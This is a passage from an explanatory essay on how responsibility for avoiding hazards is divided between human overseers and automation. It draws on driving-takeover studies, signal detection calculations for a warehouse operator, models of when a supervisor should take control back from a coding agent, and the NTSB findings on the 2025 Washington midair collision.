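But people supervising the automation reacted later than people driving by hand. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, people driving by hand reacted on average 0.6 seconds before the crossing began, while people supervising reacted 0.4 seconds after. Supervising drivers were also about 0.6 seconds slower to react to a pedestrian from the right and 1 second slower to react to an oncoming car that turned across the road. They were less likely to react to pedestrians who ended up not crossing.

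Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured reactions. They counted turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees as a reaction, and people driving by hand may sometimes turn it that far for other reasons. But a real delay is plausible. Someone driving by hand can ease off slightly in case a pedestrian steps out. A supervisor has to interrupt the automation to do the same, so she may wait until she is sure the pedestrian will step out.

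### How long a takeover takes

In the Volvo and Leeds experiments, drivers had to realize by themselves that they should take over, but a system that can detect its limits can ask them to. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers. Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road.

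In studies with a longer average takeover time, the times also varied more between drivers. A designer who allows only for the average will therefore leave many drivers too little time, especially where takeovers are slow. Calvert and colleagues cite takeover times ranging from 2 to 26 seconds.

A request solves only part of the problem, because the machine can make one only if it detects the hazard or at least recognizes that it may fail. In the warehouse, the robot could request help with the bent bracket but not with a pallet that its scanner had missed. A person can also take over quickly without yet understanding what is wrong. The operators who arrived early for their shifts were building that understanding, which an alarm doesn't provide.

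### What the remedies achieve

Many newer cars use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. In the Volvo experiments, a person in the back seat did this instead, watching video of the driver's face and triggering reminders according to fixed rules. In the second experiment, for example, a driver who looked away for more than 3.4 seconds saw a message, and after more than 7 seconds also felt the car slow slightly.

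Victor and colleagues found that from 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for drivers without them. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for longer than 8 seconds. It is uncertain whether the reminders prevented any crashes, because the drivers without them had a car that braked by itself. Even with the reminders, 28 percent of drivers crashed.

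Monitoring could still help identify drivers who are likely to respond badly. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues of the half hour before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, stared too fixedly at the centre of it, or responded slowly to reminders. About 70 percent of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A car that detected these patterns could slow down or leave a longer gap before a hazard appeared.

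Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said that their car's automation beeped at them when they stopped paying attention and then switched itself off. This may teach drivers to stay attentive, but it also gives control to someone who has just shown that they aren't ready to drive. One driver had trouble proving that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the automation off.

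Requiring hands on the wheel made no measurable difference in the Volvo experiments. Among drivers given the same classroom training, 9 of 30 crashed with the requirement and 7 of 30 without it, and both groups began steering at about the same time. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The requirement may also work better for other kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster when the automation failed without warning. A driver holding the wheel can feel it move if the car steers the wrong way, but she can't feel that the car won't respond to a garbage bag ahead.

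Training had disappointing results too. The 60 drivers in the third Volvo experiment had a 30-minute class, with videos of situations in which they would have to step in. Sixteen of them crashed (27 percent), compared with 5 of the 16 who had only read a two-page manual (31 percent). Experiencing a failure did not reliably help either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag.

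Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, they should learn general strategies for solving problems instead of a fixed response to each fault. Operators of the best automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least day-to-day practice.

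Another experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report tested alternating between manual and automatic control. Eighteen young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated the cycle four times. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they went back to manual control, but ten minutes of automation is far too short to test whether skills fade over months or years. While a task was automated, participants reported only 25 to 50 percent of the small errors that the experimenters had built into it.

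Changing who does the task is more sensible than making the machine less consistent. The people who worked with variable automation were better at catching its failures, but no company would want its robots to make extra mistakes to keep the operator alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if its designers deliberately raised its failure rate.

According to one of the propositions accompanying the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a human operator will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This is a claim for debate at the thesis defence, not a measured result, but it fits the Volvo findings, in which the drivers with low trust expected trouble and none of them crashed.

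A good automated car is safe most of the time, so to keep its driver continuously alert to danger, the designer would have to mislead her about the danger or make her work harder than she would driving by hand. Even then, it would be hard to check whether she felt responsible. Suryana found that data on behaviour in a simulator could help assess whether a car responded to human reasons, but not whether responsibility traced back to a person who understood their role. Likewise, a camera can confirm that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not that she knows she has to act next.

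Giving the overseer fewer other tasks is a simple remedy with better support. In the 1993 study, complacency disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch. However, their sessions lasted 30 minutes, and failures were common. An operator who only watched near-perfect robots for eight hours would still have to cope with fading attention and rare hazards, so she would probably need regular breaks or a colleague to swap with.

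### From the laboratory to professional overseers

Most of these participants were not professional overseers, and they knew they were in an experiment. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that their track had no other traffic, that test leaders sat in the car and that the balloon did not look like a real car. Some drivers said that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. People may also trust a car more when their own employer built it. For these reasons, 28 percent is a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road.

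Professionals have more training and more at stake, but the expert participants in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed were also prone to complacency and automation bias. A paid safety operator was in the driver's seat when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Professionals also encounter failures much less often than people in experiments do. Participants in the flight simulation had to correct between 2 and 7 faults every ten minutes, and the Leeds drivers met an event about once a minute. A warehouse operator might go months without a serious failure. Judging from the luggage experiment, she would miss a larger share of failures than participants who expect one at any moment, and she has far longer to get used to the machine working.

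However, experiments with scripted failures do not measure some of what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that researchers tend to see variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, yet few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. An experienced operator who slows the robots because the floor looks wet may prevent an accident that no experimenter would have thought to include, and a detection score would not count this.

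Driving is also an unusually hard case because drivers have so little time to react. Bainbridge thought an operator could safely shut down a slowly changing plant by hand after spending several minutes working out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

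## How can the best division be calculated?

A machine that catches most hazards by itself may still need an overseer, and how much she adds depends on how many of the remaining hazards she catches. In an invented example, a warehouse has 1,000 hazards in a year, and its robots catch 900 of them. If the overseer independently catches 70 percent of the other 100, 30 hazards get through. If she relies on the robots and catches only 20 percent, 80 get through.

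The calculation is a simple product:

hazards that get through = all hazards × machine's miss rate × (1 − operator's catch rate among the machine's misses)

For the independent operator, this is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 30 unhandled hazards. Because people notice less when they rely on a machine, a better machine can leave more hazards unhandled. If new robots catch 950 hazards but the operator's catch rate falls from 70 to 20 percent, 40 get through instead of 30. The robots would have to catch at least 963 to make up for her lower catch rate. She is still better than no operator, since the original robots would let 100 hazards through on their own.

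### When both miss the same hazards

The figure of 30 holds only if the operator is as good at catching the robots' misses as she is at catching other hazards. Suppose 60 of the robots' 100 misses happen in unlit aisles, where she catches only 10 percent, and she catches 70 percent of the other 40. She catches 6 + 28 = 34 of the robots' misses, and 66 get through. She could still catch 70 percent of all 1,000 hazards if she did slightly better on those the robots also catch.

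With scores of 90 and 70 percent, anywhere from 0 to 100 hazards could get through, because the operator's 300 misses might include all of the robots' misses or none of them. An operator who catches only half of all hazards, including half of those the robots miss, would let 50 through and so be more useful here than the one who scores 70 percent.

Douer and Meyer avoid this complication in their calculations by assuming that the human and the machine observe uncorrelated properties, such as an object's optical and electromagnetic signatures. The assumption would fail for an operator who sees only a map made from the robots' sensor data.

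### The cost of false alarms

The operator could avoid missing any hazards by keeping the robots stopped all day, but she would often be stopping them for no reason. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off and sorts her decisions into four outcomes.

| | She stops the robots | She lets them carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a hazard** | Hit | Miss |
| **There is no hazard** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

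The theory assumes that each scene gives her an impression of danger that can be expressed as a number. Hazards give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions overlap, so a harmless shadow sometimes looks more dangerous than a real pallet. In the basic version, the impressions from hazards and from harmless scenes follow two bell curves of the same width. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves' averages, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, she can't tell hazards from harmless scenes.

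She also needs a threshold, the strength of impression at which she stops the robots. Lowering it gives her more hits but also more false alarms. A better camera could improve her sensitivity and reduce both misses and false alarms, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

The best threshold depends on how common hazards are and what each error costs:

β = (probability of no hazard ÷ probability of a hazard) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

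The overseer should stop the robots when a hazard is more than β times as likely as a harmless scene to produce her impression. This threshold lies ln β ÷ d′ above the midpoint between the average impression from a hazard and the average impression from a harmless scene.

Suppose the 1,000 hazards in the example are spread over 10,000 scenes, a needless stop costs $100 and a missed hazard costs $600. Then β = 9 × 1/6 = 1.5. If the operator's d′ is 1.58, she does best by catching 70 percent of the hazards and stopping the robots in 15 percent of the harmless scenes. If only one scene in 100 contained a hazard, β would be 16.5, and she would catch just 16 percent of the hazards at the best threshold. Even an attentive operator who weighs the costs correctly will therefore miss a larger share of hazards when they are rare.

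### Combining the scene with the machine's alarm

Now suppose she also receives the robots' alarms. The robots catch 900 hazards but also raise false alarms in 900 of the 9,000 harmless scenes. Half of their 1,800 alarms are real, so the odds of a hazard after an alarm are even. The 8,200 scenes without an alarm include only 100 hazards, so the odds there are 81 to 1 against a hazard.

Douer and Meyer explain that a rational operator should then use two thresholds, a low one after an alarm and a high one when there is none. In the example, β is 1/6 after an alarm and 13.5 without one. At the higher threshold, she catches about 20 percent of the hazards that the robots miss. The figure is the same in the case of reliance, but here it results from a sensible calculation by someone who looks at every scene.

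The table compares several arrangements, assuming that the operator and the robots make independent errors.

| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 297 | 1,329 | $311,100 |
| Robots alone | 100 | 900 | $150,000 |
| Either can stop the robots, and she ignores the alarms when judging a scene | 30 | 2,096 | $227,600 |
| Either can stop the robots, and she uses a higher threshold when there is no alarm | 80 | 960 | $144,000 |
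| She makes every decision, using both thresholds | 105 | 631 | $126,100 |

The arrangement that misses the fewest hazards costs more than letting the robots work alone, because it adds 1,196 needless stops. The cheapest arrangement misses slightly more hazards than the robots do by themselves. When the operator can cancel alarms, she cancels about 330 false ones and about 24 real ones.

This ranking depends on the cost of a missed hazard. If it is more than about $2,300, an operator who ignores the alarms does better than one who uses the higher threshold when there is no alarm. When a miss could cause a serious injury, the company should therefore want her to search as if she had no information from the robots, and should accept the extra stops.

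A company can also use false alarms to distinguish sensible reliance from neglect. An operator who looks at every scene and uses the high threshold would catch 20 percent of the robots' misses and add about 60 needless stops. An operator who looks at only two scenes in seven and keeps her old threshold would catch the same share of misses but add about 340.

Designers can help by passing on more than a yes-or-no alarm. Douer and Meyer cite a result by Pollack and Madans on the best sensitivity that two independent detectors can reach together:

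d′ (combined) = √(d′ (human)² + d′ (machine)²)

In the example, the robots' d′ is about 2.56 and the combined maximum is 3.01. The operator with two thresholds reaches about 2.7. She falls short of the maximum partly because an alarm sounds the same whether the robots' reading was barely over the limit or far above it. Showing her the reading would recover some of that information.

### How much does the human influence the outcome?

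Douer and Meyer use the same theory to calculate the human's share of causal responsibility. Their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model asks how uncertain the outcome would remain for someone who knew everything about the machine's part in it:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

- Z is the action that the human and machine together end up carrying out, such as stopping the robots or letting them continue.
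- Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements.
- Yₐ is its analysis of them, in the form of a probability for each possible state of the world.
- Yₛ is the action that the machine selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of uncertainty. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over the possible actions. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.
- H(Z | …) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once the machine's variables are known.

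The model excludes random noise inside the system, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. A score of 0 means the machine's variables completely determine the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of them.

For an operator who receives an alarm and makes the final decision, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z), where Y is whether there was an alarm. The last arrangement in the warehouse example gives these counts:

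| | Robots stop | Robots carry on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 1,447 | 353 | 1,800 |
| **No alarm** | 80 | 8,120 | 8,200 |

The robots stop in about 15 percent of scenes, so H(Z) is 0.62 bits. After an alarm they stop 80 percent of the time, which leaves 0.71 bits of uncertainty. Without an alarm they stop 1 percent of the time, which leaves 0.08 bits. The weighted average of the remaining uncertainty is 0.18 × 0.71 + 0.82 × 0.08 = 0.19 bits. The operator's causal responsibility is 0.19 ÷ 0.62, or about 31 percent, even though she makes every final decision.

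Suppose the company then buys robots that catch 99 percent of hazards and raise false alarms in 1 percent of harmless scenes. A rational operator would overrule them only three or four times in 10,000 scenes, down from 433. Her score falls below 1 percent, although her authority, eyesight and job description haven't changed.

Douer and Meyer found the same pattern when they applied the model to a weapon that classifies targets and needs a human's decision to engage them. Their results depend mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the human's. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive, the human's responsibility dropped below 20 percent, and above a ratio of three it was close to zero. When the two were equally sensitive, the human's responsibility was 40 to 60 percent if both were good detectors and 60 to 80 percent if both were poor, since the human has little reason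 to rely on a poor machine.

These figures assume that the human and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of error is and how common targets are. When they disagreed strongly, the human relied less on the machine. At a sensitivity ratio of three, the human's responsibility rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent when their thresholds, measured by β, differed by more than a factor of ten.

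In the model, it made no difference whether the weapon waited for the human's approval or went ahead unless she objected, because the information was the same in both cases and the model ignores time. In practice, the difference is important for hazards, because an operator who looks away would prevent an attack in the first case and permit it in the second.

An earlier measure, by Chockler and Halpern, applies to a single past event. It gives a party a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed for that party's action to have made a difference. If the operator and the robot both stop for a pallet, and either stop would have been enough, the operator scores 1/2. Douer and Meyer wanted an average over future events instead, so that designers could compare systems before building them.

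That average helps identify overseers who have a formal duty but almost no influence. It doesn't measure whether the influence is good. An operator who ignored the alarms and stopped the robots at random would score 100 percent. The measure also gives little weight to rare interventions, so someone who overrules the machine once a year and saves a life would score almost zero. An operator with a low score could still be to blame if she was able to intervene and chose not to.

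Douer and Meyer conclude that a human has significant causal responsibility only when she contributes something the machine lacks, such as independent information or better judgment about what to do. They warn that adding a person to an increasingly capable system may serve only to satisfy a regulation. In the warehouse, giving the operator the visitor calendar would probably increase her influence more than another approval button would.

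### Choosing who has control from moment to moment

The divisions described so far are fixed, but the party better able to avoid hazards can change within a single trip. A driver may see well until she enters fog, while a car's sensor works in fog until mud covers it. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) trained a program, which they call the manager, to hand control to whichever party could sense well enough.

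The researchers used a simple two-dimensional driving simulator with a simulated human driver. The car followed a fixed route through a junction, and whoever had control could only speed up or slow down. Other vehicles did not give way, so the driver had to detect them in time to avoid a collision. The researchers weakened each driver's sensing separately. The human had to contend with fog and darkness, the automated driver could not detect vehicles of a certain colour, and both had blocked areas of view.

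At each step, the manager received an image of what each driver could perceive, along with information such as the weather. It learned by trial and error from a single score at the end of each drive, without being told which driver was better in fog. The score was 100 − s − d if the car reached its destination and −100 − s − d if it didn't, where s is the number of steps and d is the number of times the manager switched drivers and immediately switched back.

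In tests, the manager had no avoidable collisions, meaning ones the other driver would have prevented, even when the researchers added errors to its information about fog and darkness. A manager that chose at random at fixed intervals had as many as 26 avoidable collisions in some conditions. When both drivers' sensing was bad enough to cause a crash, choosing between them usually didn't help. The manager couldn't stop the car or refuse the trip, options a designer would want when neither driver can perceive the hazard.

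The main weakness is that Fuchs and colleagues assumed both drivers were always ready to take over. In one T-junction condition, the manager changed control about 31 times per drive on average, plus 16 or 17 immediate reversals, although either driver could have completed the route alone. The drive took at least 165 steps, or about 17 seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. Real drivers can need several seconds for one takeover. A usable manager would have to account for that delay. It would also have to work out what the human can see, information that the simulator supplied here.

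### When to take control back

Handing over control too often is a problem with software too, but if a supervisor waits too long, one mistake may lead to others. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misinterpret the result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a supervisor should step in if errors cluster in this way.

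The model has two regimes. In the first, the human directs the work with AI assistance and decides how much effort to spend on checking. In the second, the AI works autonomously with only a small automatic safeguard. The first is more reliable and more expensive.

Errors in the model are of two types. A state incident is a false belief or report about the project, such as a claim that a necessary file is missing. An action incident is an attempt to do something impossible or not allowed. The rate of each type is:

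current incident rate = baseline rate + contributions from earlier incidents, which fade with time

Mathematicians call this a Hawkes process, and one example is an earthquake and its aftershocks. Suppose each incident causes an average of half another incident. A single incident then produces a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 incidents, including itself. If checking reduces that average to a quarter, the total falls to about 1.33. In the simulations, checking reduces these follow-on incidents but not the baseline.

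Yan and colleagues looked for such clusters in two datasets of real agent records. In the first, which covered coding sessions, they fitted the model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. The second contained 9,017 decisions, 270 of them failures, from tests in which agents had competing goals. Taking earlier incidents into account improved the predictions in both datasets. They call these analyses exploratory, and the incident labels in the coding data are provisional. Better prediction doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a hard task could cause both.

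The supervisor aims to maximize the quality of the finished project and the progress along the way, minus the costs of operation, checking, instability and changing control. The solution is a policy that sets how hard to check and how urgently to change regime, given the recent incidents. The urgency is a rate ν. The change happens at a random time, after an average wait of 1/ν, and the probability that it happens within a time h is 1 − e^(−νh).

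The researchers trained the policy in a simulation and compared it with staying in one regime throughout. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better, and the units have no meaning outside the simulation.

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the human in control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| The same learning method without a memory of when incidents happened | −95.0 | −97.2 |
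| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | not applicable |
| Human in control throughout | not applicable | −96.0 |
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Without a memory of recent incidents, the learned policy did worse than leaving the human in control. In a typical simulated run, the policy treated taking over as more urgent after a cluster of incidents, then checked less and became readier to hand control back after a quiet period. The project's current quality is therefore an incomplete guide, because a recent cluster can still make new errors likely even when the project looks fine.

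The best amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human's share of the time was 0.9 percent if incidents had half the baseline tendency to cause others, 46 percent at the baseline and 74 percent at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75 to 125 percent of its baseline cut the human's share from 76 to 14 percent. A higher fee for changing control made whichever party started in control more likely to keep it.

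A company would therefore need to measure its own costs and error patterns before using this model to recommend a share of human time. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens and that her checking makes errors less likely to lead to more errors. The first assumption fails if nobody recognizes that a report is false. The method is also unsuitable as an emergency stop because there is a random delay before a takeover, and the researchers say that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

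### Inferring shares from behaviour

Another approach is to learn the division from people who already share the duty. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of Boston traffic to estimate how drivers divide the work of avoiding each other.

Their method starts from a control barrier function, a number that stays at or above zero while the vehicles are safe, such as the gap between two cars minus a minimum distance. A rule limits how quickly this number may fall as it approaches zero. The researchers split the effort of obeying the rule between the two cars and add a term γ for each, which is positive if the car takes more than an even share and negative if it takes less. The two values must add up to at least zero, so that if one car takes a smaller share, the other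 makes up the difference.

The estimated shares matched ordinary expectations. The car behind had more responsibility than the car in front, and a car waiting at a junction had to give way to one already crossing. Cosner and colleagues then tested three rules in 120 simulated scenarios of 10 seconds each. Safety violations occurred in one scenario (0.83 percent) with the learned shares, three (2.5 percent) with an even split, and one (0.83 percent) when the car prepared for the worst that others could do. With so few violations, the difference in safety could easily be due to chance. The worst-case car also covered less distance and spent more time off the road.

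Duties are also hard to infer from behaviour. A driver who slows down may have had to, or may have been looking for a parking space. The researchers handle this by preferring the largest shares consistent with the recorded driving, which assumes something about drivers' motives. Even a perfect estimate would describe what Boston drivers do, which may differ from what they ought to do.

### What is hard to measure

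The share of the robots' misses that the operator catches is the most important number in the warehouse example and one of the hardest to obtain. With 100 misses, an observed share of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the robots miss one hazard a month, collecting 100 misses takes more than eight years, and the robots, the operator and the warehouse will all have changed by then. Douer and Meyer note a similar difficulty with their measure, which assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time.

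The company could plant test hazards to collect data faster. But signal detection theory predicts that people lower their thresholds when hazards become more common, so an operator who expects tests will probably catch a larger share of hazards than she would on an ordinary day. The tests would also cover only the kinds of hazard that somebody thought to plant.

Hazards that both parties miss may leave no record at all until someone gets hurt. If the errors are independent, the company can estimate their number from the hazards that were found:

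missed by both = (found only by the robots × found only by the operator) ÷ found by both

In the original example, this gives 270 × 70 ÷ 630 = 30, which is correct. With the unlit aisles, it gives 234 × 34 ÷ 666, or about 12, when the true number is 66. The estimate is too low when the two parties tend to miss the same hazards, so the company would need an inspection that uses neither the robots' sensors nor the operator's cameras, such as someone walking the aisles with a torch.

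Costs are uncertain too. A company can calculate the cost of a needless stop from the time lost, but the cost of a miss is harder to estimate because the result might be anything from a dented box to a death. The company can still check whether a different estimate would change the decision. In the warehouse, the operator should search independently if a miss costs $5,000 and also if it costs $5 million, so the managers can tell her how to look without first agreeing on an exact price for an injury.

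## Who must avoid a collision in the air when controller, pilot and drone see different things?

Pilots and air traffic controllers share the duty to avoid collisions, although they see different things. A pilot sees what is outside the cockpit, while a controller with radar sees the positions of all nearby aircraft. American rules let a controller pass part of the duty to a pilot who has the other aircraft in sight. A proposed rule for drones would divide the duty similarly, but with radio signals instead of eyesight.

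### See and avoid

The basic rule, section 91.113 of the US aviation regulations (eCFR, *Right-of-way rules*), requires everyone operating an aircraft to be vigilant enough to "see and avoid other aircraft" whenever the weather permits, even when controllers are guiding the flight. When two aircraft of the same category converge, the section requires the pilot who has the other aircraft on the right to give way. An overtaking pilot must pass well clear on the right. Powered aircraft give way to gliders, and both give way to balloons.

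Some of these rules place the duty to give way on the pilot who is better able to see or steer. An overtaking pilot has the slower aircraft in front of her, while its pilot would have to look backwards to see her. Other aircraft must give way to a balloon, which can barely steer. But a pilot with the right of way must still watch for other aircraft, so if one pilot fails to look, the other may prevent the collision.

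Eyesight is a weak safeguard, however. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reviewed the research. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Airplane pilots spend only about 30 to 35 percent of their time scanning outside, and an aircraft on a collision course is hard to notice because it moves little in the pilot's window. In a model based on test flights, with two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, the probability that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft doesn't reach 85 percent until 12 seconds before the collision, when they are about 740 metres apart.

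### How visual separation moves the duty

In Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest US airports, controllers must usually keep an airliner and a helicopter 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Visual separation replaces these distances with a person's judgment. Sometimes a tower controller watches both aircraft and directs them, but often a pilot takes over keeping them apart.

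The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. Its instructions to controllers, in FAA's *Section 2. Visual Separation*, set out the steps for handing the job to a pilot:

1. The controller tells the pilot the other aircraft's position, direction and type, and also its intention unless that is obvious.
2. The pilot reports that the other aircraft is in sight.
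3. The controller instructs the pilot to maintain visual separation from it, or approves the pilot's own request to do so.

At the third step, the pilot becomes responsible for manoeuvring to stay clear of that aircraft, and no minimum distance applies. According to Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, a guide to the FAA's manual for pilots, accepting this responsibility means watching the other aircraft constantly. A pilot who loses sight of it must promptly tell the controller. Otherwise the responsibility lasts until the two flight paths diverge.

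The controller no longer has to maintain the standard distance but must still warn the pilots if their aircraft get dangerously close. The pilot already had a general duty to see and avoid other traffic, but now nobody else is keeping this particular aircraft at a safe distance.

The procedure suits perception-based allocation well because the pilot can see the hazard, is flying the aircraft, and knows the duty is hers, having accepted it aloud. Designers could use the same steps for a warehouse robot, which might report a pallet, accept the duty to avoid it, and send a message if it lost track of the pallet.

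But the procedure relies on the controller and the pilot both being human. They share a vocabulary, and a pilot who is unsure can say so or ask a question. A machine's designer has to decide in advance what counts as having an object in sight and how much doubt should trigger a warning.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, the crew of an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River using night-vision goggles. The flight was the pilot's annual evaluation, and an instructor handled the radio. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. To make room for departures, the tower controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, so the jet had to circle and then cross the helicopter's route.

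About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a CRJ (the jet's model) was just south of the Wilson Bridge and "circling to runway three three". The crew didn't hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. The instructor replied almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and requested visual separation, which the controller approved.

The jet was then about 7.5 miles from the helicopter and was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. From the helicopter, they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. Investigators concluded that the instructor had not positively identified flight 5342 and had probably picked out the wrong airplane. He would have expected the jet to head for runway 1, on his right, because only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33 in the previous year.

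About 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew had the CRJ in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight and requested visual separation, and the controller again approved.

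About 6 seconds before impact, the helicopter's instructor told the pilot to "kinda come left". A left turn would have taken the helicopter away from airplanes bound for runway 1, but flight 5342 was coming from the left. The two aircraft collided at a height of about 278 feet. All 64 people on the jet and the 3 in the helicopter died.

| | What they could see or hear | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|
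| **Controller** | Both aircraft on the radar display, and the conflict alert | Which lights the instructor was looking at, and the fact that parts of two messages had not got through |
| **Helicopter crew** | The lights of several airplanes to the south | Which light was flight 5342, and the fact that it was circling |
| **Jet's crew** | The controller's half of the conversation, and a cockpit alert | The helicopter's half, which was on another frequency, and a clear view of its lights against those of the city |

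The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. If they were listening when he approved visual separation, they may have felt reassured that the helicopter crew would avoid them. About 19 seconds before impact, their collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" without giving a direction. They were busy lining up with the runway and were trained not to manoeuvre on this alert alone. The system's stronger warnings, which include manoeuvring instructions, don't operate that close to the ground. The crew reacted to the helicopter only about a second before the collision.

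The controller had the best information about where the two aircraft were. He later said he had noticed that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. Investigators concluded that if he had told either crew where the other aircraft was and which way to turn or climb, that crew could have averted the collision.

But the controller was handling the helicopters as well as the airplanes, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequencies. He and their pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. Homendy explained that asking whether the pilot still had the jet in sight took less thought than putting together a full warning.

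The conflict alert gave the controller little help in judging the danger. In the half hour before the collision, the same alert was audible in the background of 18 of his transmissions. The investigators cited research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are nuisances. The alert also looks and sounds the same whether two aircraft are about to collide or are already moving apart, so a controller has to work out how urgent it is.

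### Who else could have seen the danger

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of the probable cause. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed it, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow". Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors.

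The route left almost no room for mistakes. A helicopter over the river's east bank at the maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within its specifications, so the crew probably believed they were below 200 feet when they weren't.

Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on this route and a connecting one came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times. The FAA had radar data on these encounters, but nobody there was using it to track them. A single controller at night may struggle to notice a conflict that develops over two minutes, but an analyst could have found this pattern in the data. If the duty depends on what a party could have perceived with reasonable effort, the FAA had a duty to move the route or stop helicopters from using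 it when jets were landing on runway 33.

### A report that nobody could check

The duty to keep the aircraft apart passed to the helicopter crew because the instructor said he had the jet in sight. The controller could not verify this. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test for knowledge, it was wrong to rely on the instructor's report, which would have been good evidence only if he would not have made it without seeing the right airplane.

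Others around the airport were also careless about such reports. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had spotted the traffic, if he knew it was far away. In November 2024, inspectors found a few cases in which a controller told arriving pilots that a helicopter had them in sight before its crew had said so. These shortcuts saved time and usually did no harm.

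A mistaken report can be worse than no report, because it may lead one person to watch less closely when nobody else is watching. Investigators thought the controller expected the helicopter to stay clear, which would have made the conflict harder for him to notice. The Volvo drivers who trusted their car to handle an obstacle made a similar mistake.

Asking pilots for more detail would not always solve the problem. Two minutes before the collision, the approaching airplanes were all in roughly the same direction, so reporting the correct direction would have done little to show which one a pilot had seen. Twenty seconds before, the controller could have recognized the error if the instructor had said the jet was ahead to his right, but there would have been little time to correct it. It would be safer to keep aircraft the standard distance apart until the pilot can tell the relevant one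 from the others.

A machine's report could be easier to check, because a robot could send the coordinates of the object it is tracking and the overseer's computer could compare them with other data. This works only if the overseer has an independent source of information. Radar would have been one in Washington, but the warehouse operator has nothing to compare with a robot's report of a bent bracket.

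### Changes after the collision

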